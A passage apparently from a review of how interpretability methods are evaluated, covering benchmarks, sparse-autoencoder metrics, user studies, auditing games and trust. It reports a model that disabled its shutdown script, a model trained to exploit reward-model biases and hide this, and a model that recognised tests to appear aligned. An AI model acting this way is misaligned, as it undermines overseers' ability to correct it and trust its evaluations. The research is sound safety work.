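Researchers can also build a known mechanism into a network. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each trained so that a chosen circuit carries out a known algorithm. The training swaps activations between runs on different inputs and penalizes the network unless its output changes as the algorithm predicts. It also penalizes any effect from parts outside the circuit, which addresses much of the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found.

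The benchmark could distinguish between some circuit-finding methods. ACDC was substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, but statistically indistinguishable from a method based on integrated gradients. *InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis because a method that fails on these networks will not be faithful on the largest language models. "Worst-case" is an odd name for a test that is meant to be easy. A network trained to keep its algorithm in one place may be easier to explain than one trained without that constraint, so good results on this benchmark are weaker evidence than bad ones.

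### Training a model to hold a secret

The third approach is to train an ordinary language model to have a hidden habit or piece of knowledge. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 of these models, many also trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour when asked. An automated investigator's success in finding that behaviour varied greatly with the training method. Models trained on documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it.

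If a model will reveal a secret when asked, recovering that secret does not show that a tool for reading activations works. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by training models to follow a known decision tree and to explain their decisions faithfully, unfaithfully or not at all. It counts only a tool's improvement over questioning the model and observing its behaviour.

The more serious objection is that training on one narrow subject leaves unusually obvious marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's in 33 model organisms and found such marks even on unrelated text. They completely masked the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

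Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They taught small language models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily tools found the habit should therefore come mostly from how the model had acquired it. They made 61 models this way and 96 more by distillation, in which a new model learns from the replies of one that already has the habit.

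Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The teacher's training mattered too:

| How the model acquired the habit | Identified by activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Distilled from a model trained on documents or demonstrations | 21.7% or 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on preferred and rejected replies | 5.6% |
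| Habit worked into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |

The last row is closest to how a model might pick up a habit by accident. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy recommended in the 2025 paper, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are harder to read because they learn from replies in the teacher's normal style rather than from stylistically odd training texts.

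This is strong evidence for the objection, and it bears on the secret-word results that favoured activation verbalizers, since those all came from models trained for the purpose. The models here had only about a billion parameters and the habits were trivial, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models or less trivial habits. Nobody knows whether a naturally acquired habit would fall between 5.6% and 41.1%, or where in that range.

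### Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks

All of this tests explanation methods. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the metrics instead. Chanin had helped to write both SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, and used the second to check the first. The audit covers six of SAEBench's tests. Three are familiar from earlier sections: sparse probing, label scores and RAVEL's editing test. A fourth, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. The other two work by removing latents:

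- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two attributes always go together, such as profession and gender. It then removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several professions and removes the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.

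Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If a metric's scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Two SAEs' scores must therefore differ by about 3.93s for the gap to be reliable at the usual 95% level, a threshold that allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

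| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Label scores | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, one SAE would need to score nearly twice as much as another before a single run of each could tell them apart.

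Next, Chanin trained four very different SAEs and scored them at intervals during training. Most metrics rose, but TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs when they removed 50 or more latents. Even at its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR fell in two of the four. Training rewards reconstruction rather than meaningful latents, so a falling score could in principle be correct. But if these scores were correct, an SAE would get worse at separating concepts almost from the start of training, even as the other measures of the same ability improved.

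People who design SAEs usually compare close variants, so Chanin also trained four that differed in a single setting, each with three different seeds. For each of 34 scores, the audit split the variation into parts due to the variant, the seed and fluctuation between checkpoints. Only 7 scores carried a clear signal about the variant. Three were sae-probes with 1 and with 5 latents, and RAVEL's combined score. The other four were basic measures of reconstruction and of how many latents ever fire. This is a problem because good reconstruction is a poor guide to good latents, as Matching Pursuit's results on *SynthSAEBench* show.

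The metrics also agreed less with one another when the SAEs were similar. Among the scores with a usable signal, the average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even the rankings of the similar SAEs from sparse probing with 1 latent and with 10 had a correlation of −0.4. Some loss of agreement is inevitable when the candidates are almost equally good, and rankings of four items are coarse. The low average is therefore better evidence that the metrics can't detect small differences than that they measure the wrong thing.

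To find out what they measure, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and compared each metric's scores with how closely the SAE's directions matched the planted ones. Label scores and RAVEL had to sit this out, since artificial directions have no words or cities attached. The table gives rank correlations for the planted directions that the SAEs were large enough to learn:

| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
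|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs got worse SCR scores. SCR looks respectable with the standard 10 removed, but a perfect dictionary, made from the planted directions, still scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and how well SAEs matched the planted directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each figure comes from only five SAEs. TPP at its standard setting had no relation to that match. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either metric to judge SAEs.

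Sparse probing did best, but its scores approach the maximum long before the SAEs are good. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single directions, while the SAEs' match with the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In a control in the audit's appendix, Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE among its latents, so that each latent fired at the right times but had the wrong direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and label scores did not noticeably change, but RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, SCR from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. This complicates the audit's verdict, because the two metrics that failed its other tests detected the damage, while the one that best tracked the planted dictionary did not.

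### Tests that a metric should pass

Chanin lists five requirements for a metric: it should track the truth where it is known, rise during training, give consistent results when repeated, show differences between SAEs that are larger than its noise, and not depend on arbitrary settings. With small changes, these requirements also apply to metrics for attributions and verbalizers.

The requirement about training is one case of a broader test. Even when researchers don't know the true explanation, they often know which of two explanations must be worse, and a metric should rank that one lower. For example, a shuffled SAE is worse than the intact one, and a LIME attribution from 100 altered copies is, on average, a worse estimate than one from 5,000. A blurred attribution map is no more informative than the original, but it usually scored higher on ROAR.

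The noisier a metric is, the larger the difference between two methods must be for the metric to detect it. A score that varies by 0.02 between runs can show that one method is far better than another, but not that a small design change improved a method. Anyone who publishes a ranking can easily measure this variation by running the metric several times on the same explanation.

It takes more judgement to decide whether sensitivity to settings is a defect. On the loan file, LIME scored better than SHAP on infidelity when the evaluator removed one input, and worse when the evaluator removed them all. The two settings test different things, and an evaluator can justify choosing one. Nobody has a comparable reason for removing 500 latents rather than 10 in SCR, so a reversal between those settings is a defect.

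Evaluators should plant the known answer in several different ways, because a score on one kind of model organism may mostly reflect how its makers trained it. As Chen recommended for labels, they should also report how well someone could score without the explanation, for example by questioning the model.

No SAE metric passes every test in Chanin's audit. Sparse probing tracks the planted dictionary but can't detect wrong directions. RAVEL's combined score detects them, is repeatable and distinguishes between similar SAEs, but nobody has checked it against a known dictionary. Measuring both when a latent fires and what its direction does will require at least two scores.

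## Usefulness: whether explanations help people predict, debug and audit models

A sparse autoencoder could score well on every metric in Chanin's audit and still not help an engineer find out why a model misbehaves. Researchers measure usefulness by comparing how well someone does a task with an explanation and without it. The task may concern the model itself, such as predicting its outputs, finding the cause of a fault or uncovering a planted flaw. Results on other tasks, such as diagnosing a patient with a model's advice, also depend on how much people trust the model.

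### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how closely they resemble real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their actual work with the explanations, such as doctors diagnosing patients. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the real task. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal measure, such as how few features an explanation uses, as a proxy for its quality.

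An application-grounded experiment gives direct evidence about only one application, and it takes experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such experiments to include explanations written by people as a demanding baseline. Human-grounded experiments cost less and are easier to control. They can show, for example, that people understand an explanation under time pressure, but not that this understanding improves anyone's work. A functionally-grounded score is informative only to the extent that the measure reflects how well explanations work for people, so Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated that kind of explanation. They also allowed it when a method was immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

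Deletion curves, infidelity and automatic label scores are functionally grounded. The intruder test that Paulo and Belrose took themselves is human-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention an older version from research on topic models.

Machine learning researchers mostly evaluate explanations without user studies. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Faithfulness tests appeared in 56% of the papers and user studies in 11%. These figures are approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. The review also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

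### Predicting the model's outputs

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict what the model will return for an edited version of the input.

The loan model illustrates the counterfactual version. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.6 or more, and an applicant with a steady income (A) and a clean record (B) scores 0.9. A reader has to predict whether the bank would still approve this person without the clean record. SHAP gives B a value of 0.2, so the reader might subtract 0.2 from 0.9, get 0.7 and predict approval. The model returns 0.5, which means refusal. Subtracting LIME's coefficient for B, 0.32, gives 0.58, which correctly predicts refusal. SHAP's value is correct,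 but it doesn't measure the effect of removing B alone.

A badly designed simulation test can flatter an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built in four controls:

- **The test inputs come without explanations.** LIME's explanation includes a predicted output, so anyone who sees it beside the test input can copy the answer. In the counterfactual test, the explanation belongs to the original input and not to the edited one.
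- **People first make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations.** Examples alone teach people something about a model.
- **The model is right on half the test inputs and wrong on the other half.** If a classifier is 80% accurate, someone who just gives the correct answer each time will match it 80% of the time without understanding it. On a balanced test, that strategy matches it 50% of the time.
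- **People must answer every question.** Otherwise an explanation that covers only a few inputs could score well because people skip the rest.

Testing people on inputs they haven't seen explained also guards against the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights nouns when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Someone who noticed this pattern could predict the model's output on any text shown with highlights, but the pattern wouldn't help them with a new text that had none.

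Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, using two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions.

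Besides LIME, the experiment covered four methods. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The decision-boundary method lists small edits that lead to a different prediction. The prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by its most similar known case and shows that case. The composite combines all of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

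| | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records had a statistically significant effect. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by type of test, the prototype method significantly improved counterfactual predictions (+9.5 ± 8.6), but no method significantly improved forward predictions.

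That makes two significant results out of 20, and chance alone would produce about one if no method worked. LIME's result has a p-value of 0.014, which is above the 0.005 threshold set by a simple correction for the ten comparisons in the table. The figures also don't establish that LIME helps with tables but not with text, because the difference between its two results is about 10 points, with an interval of roughly ±13. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits, even for the methods that appeared to do nothing.

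The students saw the examples a second time when they received the explanations, so practice alone might have raised their scores. But scores changed little for most methods, which suggests that practice didn't raise them much.

Students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much they helped students in the counterfactual test. Students rated the composite among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging an explanation by how good it seems.

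Simulatability, or how well an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs, is a better test of claims about inputs and outputs than of claims about the model's internals, because a person could predict the outputs well from a false account of how the model computes them.

### Finding the cause of a fault

Debugging is closer to real use, because developers have a fault to fix and can often check the answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in plain English, to investigate five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

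The word "vodka" in the prompt did not seem to be why the model replied in Russian. Descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They began to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but forgotten to translate the replies, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. They later found training examples of this kind.

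The training examples are good evidence for the diagnosis but weaker evidence that the NLA was necessary. A developer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have searched the training data for that pattern anyway. One success also doesn't show how often the descriptions lead developers to look for a cause that doesn't exist.

Sometimes developers don't need to look at activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model was told in its prompt that it would be shut down if it requested the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was told to allow the shutdown.

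The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't satisfy together, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ruled out a more alarming explanation by reading and rewording text. A fair test of a debugging tool therefore has to let the comparison group read the model's outputs and written reasoning and change the prompt.

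### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, an investigator tries to find a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a game designed by Marks and colleagues, in which the flaw is a hidden objective.

The objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that it learns to write replies that score highly. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training had two stages:

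1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

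An investigator can easily notice chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong. But to win, the investigator must find the root cause, which is that the model knows its habits exploit documented errors in reward models.

In earlier experiments, AI investigators could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, but they failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have done little more than help them search for incriminating text. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on generic data. They used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because that model didn't know about the original game. The agent could question the target and, depending on the run, use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data.

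Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, gives the success rates for investigators without training data. They won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The results also depended on what data the investigator could search:

| Data available to search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
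|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable improvement |
| First-stage data only | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the investigator got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions of the habit as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the habit to reward models.

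Investigators did better with only the first-stage data than with all of it, and a better guess about where to look helped them more than the NLA did. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected the fault to have started there. When they had only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once.

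A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but an auditor can run the agent many times. If runs are independent, ten of them would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% at a success rate below 3%. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among eight or nine wrong ones. The NLA mainly helped investigators connect an odd habit they had already seen to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

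### How much the game resembles a real audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same kind of target had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but never the general idea. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs, which takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

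The grading could also have affected the result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the reports using a rubric from an earlier study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this rubric gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause about it. They adjusted the rubric until its scores matched their own on 22 reports, then used it unchanged for all runs. The added clause seems reasonable, since an investigator can establish the root cause without seeing the training data, but it probably favours investigators with tools that read activations. Agreement on the 22 reports also tends to overstate the rubric's accuracy, because the rubric was adjusted to fit them.

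The target is also unusual because it learned about its objective from documents that describe it, which may make the objective easy for a verbalizer to put into words. Other experiments found that habits learned from documents were easier to detect than habits acquired in some other ways. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

Individual neurons may also help in auditing games. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons in models before and after further training, and reports that they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without a trained dictionary or labelled examples. The comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

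### AI investigators and human ones

Blinded human researchers played the original version of the hidden-objective game, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only AI investigators. They caution that their results are not directly comparable even with those of the earlier AI investigators, because they used a different model and different surrounding software. The success rate of 12% to 15% is therefore a poor predictor of how well people would do.

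People might gain less from the NLA than agents do, simply because they read more slowly. The NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so its descriptions of a 50-token reply come to about 25,000 tokens. A person would need more than an hour to read them, while an agent can search or summarise them quickly. But a human expert might be better at discarding false details, or might not share the agent's tendency to search the wrong part of the training data.

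The ranking of the tools is more likely to carry over to human investigators than the success rates. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the invented Oxford study, which would be a strong clue for anyone, while the SAE's output contained no comparable clue for a person to find. But an explanation can contain information without helping people much, as Hase and Bansal found with students, so the comparison is worth running with people.

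If AI agents end up doing most audits, their success rates will matter in their own right. Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation assume human users, but an agent that audits models is also an intended user of explanations, so testing explanations with it comes close to application-grounded evaluation. Such a test would not measure whether developers can understand and check the agent's report.

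### The case for measuring usefulness directly

Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should judge their progress mainly by such tasks. Their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations for a given number of active latents. They improved the scores but couldn't tell what a lower error meant, how low it had to be or what anyone could do with the result.

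The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few latents would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, including a hidden goal in a model. The team decided to put less work into SAEs, and they doubt they could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

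They recommend that researchers choose a final goal and then a "proxy task", a measurable job on today's models where success should indicate progress towards that goal. Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector was useful because it exposed a problem that the tests had missed, whether or not anyone could fully explain how it worked.

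A proxy task can also test understanding, and Nanda and colleagues cite the hidden-objective game as an example. Elsewhere they warn that models built for an experiment are so artificial that a method may exploit quirks found nowhere else. They don't rule out such models but ask for a stronger argument that the results will carry over, and the hidden-objective game needs that argument too.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

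Lindsey's reasons partly overlap with DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues are mainly concerned that researchers can fool themselves without feedback from a task, while Lindsey puts more weight on demand for the tools. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers also need to explain past incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

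### Helping for the wrong reason

A tool can help with a task even if its explanations are wrong. When the NLA named the Oxford study, the name may have come from the verbalizer's own training rather than from the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, so it had been trained on the same invented documents. Li and colleagues found this kind of error in another verbalizer, which sometimes reported facts that it had been trained on but the target had not.

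In the game, it hardly matters whether the verbalizer gets a fact from the activation or from its own memory, because that memory is a copy of the target's and either source reveals something the target knows. The source matters a great deal when an auditor wants to know why the model gave a particular reply, since a fact the verbalizer recalls need not have influenced that reply. One way to check the source would be to give some investigators descriptions of activations from unrelated text. If they won as often as investigators with the real descriptions, the NLA would be useful for bringing out the model's knowledge but not for reading the activation.

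It is easier to test whether an advantage from the NLA was just luck, by repeating the experiment with several separately trained NLAs and several planted flaws. Mentions of reward-model bias in the NLA's descriptions jumped about halfway through its training and then fell back, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't explain why. An investigator given the NLA from that point might have done unusually well.

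Optimising for a task can also make it a worse guide to the underlying goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal. A sympathetic reply, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, treats this as the main risk of their approach.

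*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a more hostile forum post, argues that research that aims for a score tends to crowd out research that aims for understanding. Its example is the NLA, which can describe thoughts the model didn't have and gives no way to trace which part of an activation led to a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The auditing result is still evidence that an opaque tool can lead an investigator to a true conclusion, provided the investigator checks it by other means.

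A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want some researchers to keep working that way. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract more than its share of people because researchers enjoy it. They also report that Lindsey's team found concrete tasks useful for confirming a result at the end of a project, but less useful for guiding decisions along the way. Researchers who use tasks this way can catch false explanations and still choose their questions freely.

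### Whether explanations change everyday work

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work, and that people often generate and then discard them. They blame a lack of foundations, saying that researchers keep inventing methods without defining what an explanation is for, who will use it and what that person can do with it. In their review, 77% of papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined the aim of an explanation.

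An explanation can be accurate without helping its reader. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a map of a mammogram that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step. Usefulness also depends on what the reader can do. A developer who learns that a model relies on the wrong feature can retrain it, but a doctor usually can't.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The answers are more favourable to explanations than the paper's main claim:

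| Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Explanations helped significantly | 15 |
| Explanations helped moderately | 11 |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 |
| Found it hard to explain results to end users | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |

Twenty-six of the 34 respondents thought explanations had helped at least moderately, so the survey only weakly supports the claim that explanations rarely matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues reasonably caution that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Because there were only four user studies among the 34, most of the reported benefits are impressions. The survey doesn't settle whether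 explanations usually help, but it gives better evidence that users seldom find out whether they do.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle first what an explanation should achieve and for whom. They consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its increasingly accurate predictions, whereas explainability has none. Nanda and colleagues would probably agree that explainability lacks this signal, but they respond by picking a task and using whatever works on it.

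Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing whether explanations that score better on an automatic metric, such as infidelity, actually help people do a particular job, such as finding a model's errors. If they do, later studies of the same job could use the metric in place of some of the experiments with people. If they don't, a better score would be no reason to expect a more useful explanation.

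## Trust: what people report, what they do and what is warranted

Ribeiro and colleagues titled their LIME paper with a question a user might ask a model, "Why should I trust you?" Many later researchers counted an explanation as a success if people trusted the model more after seeing it. More trust can't be the right goal for every model, because people should trust an unreliable one less. A trust rating is hard to interpret without comparing it with how often the model is right.

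### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, process controls and similar systems. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or following a recommendation. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

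People can rely on automation too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after drifting off course for 24 hours while its crew relied on a faulty navigation system, an example of what Lee and See call misuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, which is disuse.

Calibrated trust is high where a system is right and low where it is wrong. A person's trust can be correct on average without being calibrated in this sense. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine cases and 55% of unusual ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A user who trusts it about 75% on every case has the correct average but trusts it too much on the unusual cases. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely trust follows differences in capability.

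Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust always concerns something specific, which they call a contract. The contract might be that the model gives correct answers, protects privacy or treats groups fairly, and a person can trust a model to do one of these and not another. They also argue that trust requires risk. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks lending to someone who defaults. In this sense, a volunteer in an online experiment who loses nothing by a wrong answer may not be able to trust the model at all.

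Their analysis of correctness is the most useful part for judging explanations. They take trusting a model to be correct to mean being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, not just believing that it is usually right. Suppose a yes-or-no model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 50%. But a user who learns about the pattern can accept its answers for salaried applicants, reverse them for the self-employed and be right 90% of the time. An explanation that revealed the pattern would therefore be very valuable, even though it would not improve the model.

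Trust in a model is warranted if it results from the model's own trustworthiness. A patient who trusts a diagnostic model because of the hospital's logo on the screen might happen to trust it to the right degree, but that trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if an update made the model unreliable. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust: the model's observable reasoning, and its behaviour, such as its record on past cases. Explanations are supposed to show the reasoning, so a misleading explanation can produce unwarranted trust even in a good model.

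### Questionnaires and satisfaction ratings

The easiest way to measure trust is to have people rate statements. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) used two common questionnaires and averaged the ratings in each. One measures satisfaction, for example by having people rate whether the explanation has enough detail, is useful for their goals, or shows how accurate the model is. The other measures trust and mistrust, with statements such as "I can trust this explanation" and "This explanation is misleading".

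A high average trust rating is good only if the model and the explanation deserve that trust, which the ratings don't measure. People may also not distinguish between the qualities researchers want to measure separately. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated a skin-cancer model's predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so most people apparently based all three on one general impression.

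Satisfaction and trust can be similar even when people's understanding differs. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 166 technology graduates maps explaining an image classifier, made with LIME, GradCAM or Guided Backprop. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one kind of object with their maps. They then estimated the classifier's accuracy on that kind of object and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

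| | GradCAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

No difference in trust or satisfaction was statistically significant. GradCAM had a small but statistically significant advantage over LIME on both tasks. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't establish that any of the three methods helped.

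Guided Backprop's trust ratings are the most worrying figures in the table, because people trusted its maps as much as the others even though the maps barely change when the model's weights are randomized. Guided Backprop also scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics that Kares and colleagues calculated. Someone who relied on the ratings and metrics, without testing what people could do with the maps, would have had no reason to prefer GradCAM.

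Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Thirty of the studies used LIME, SHAP or similar methods. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would produce, so the average may not apply to any particular system. These findings are consistent with an earlier review, cited by Kares and colleagues, in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with a random one, found that explanations raised trust.

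The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that explanations and trust are weakly correlated, but poor evidence that explanations benefit users. Most of the studies used questionnaires to measure how much people trusted a system, so a study in which explanations increased trust in wrong answers would raise the average just as much as one in which they increased trust in right answers. The correlation could also arise because people who already trust a system find its explanations clearer.

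### Measuring what people do with advice

Behaviour is better evidence than ratings, but some measures of behaviour have the same fault. Suppose that a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. People see each answer and either accept it or choose the opposite. One group sees only the answers, and the other group also sees explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
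|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
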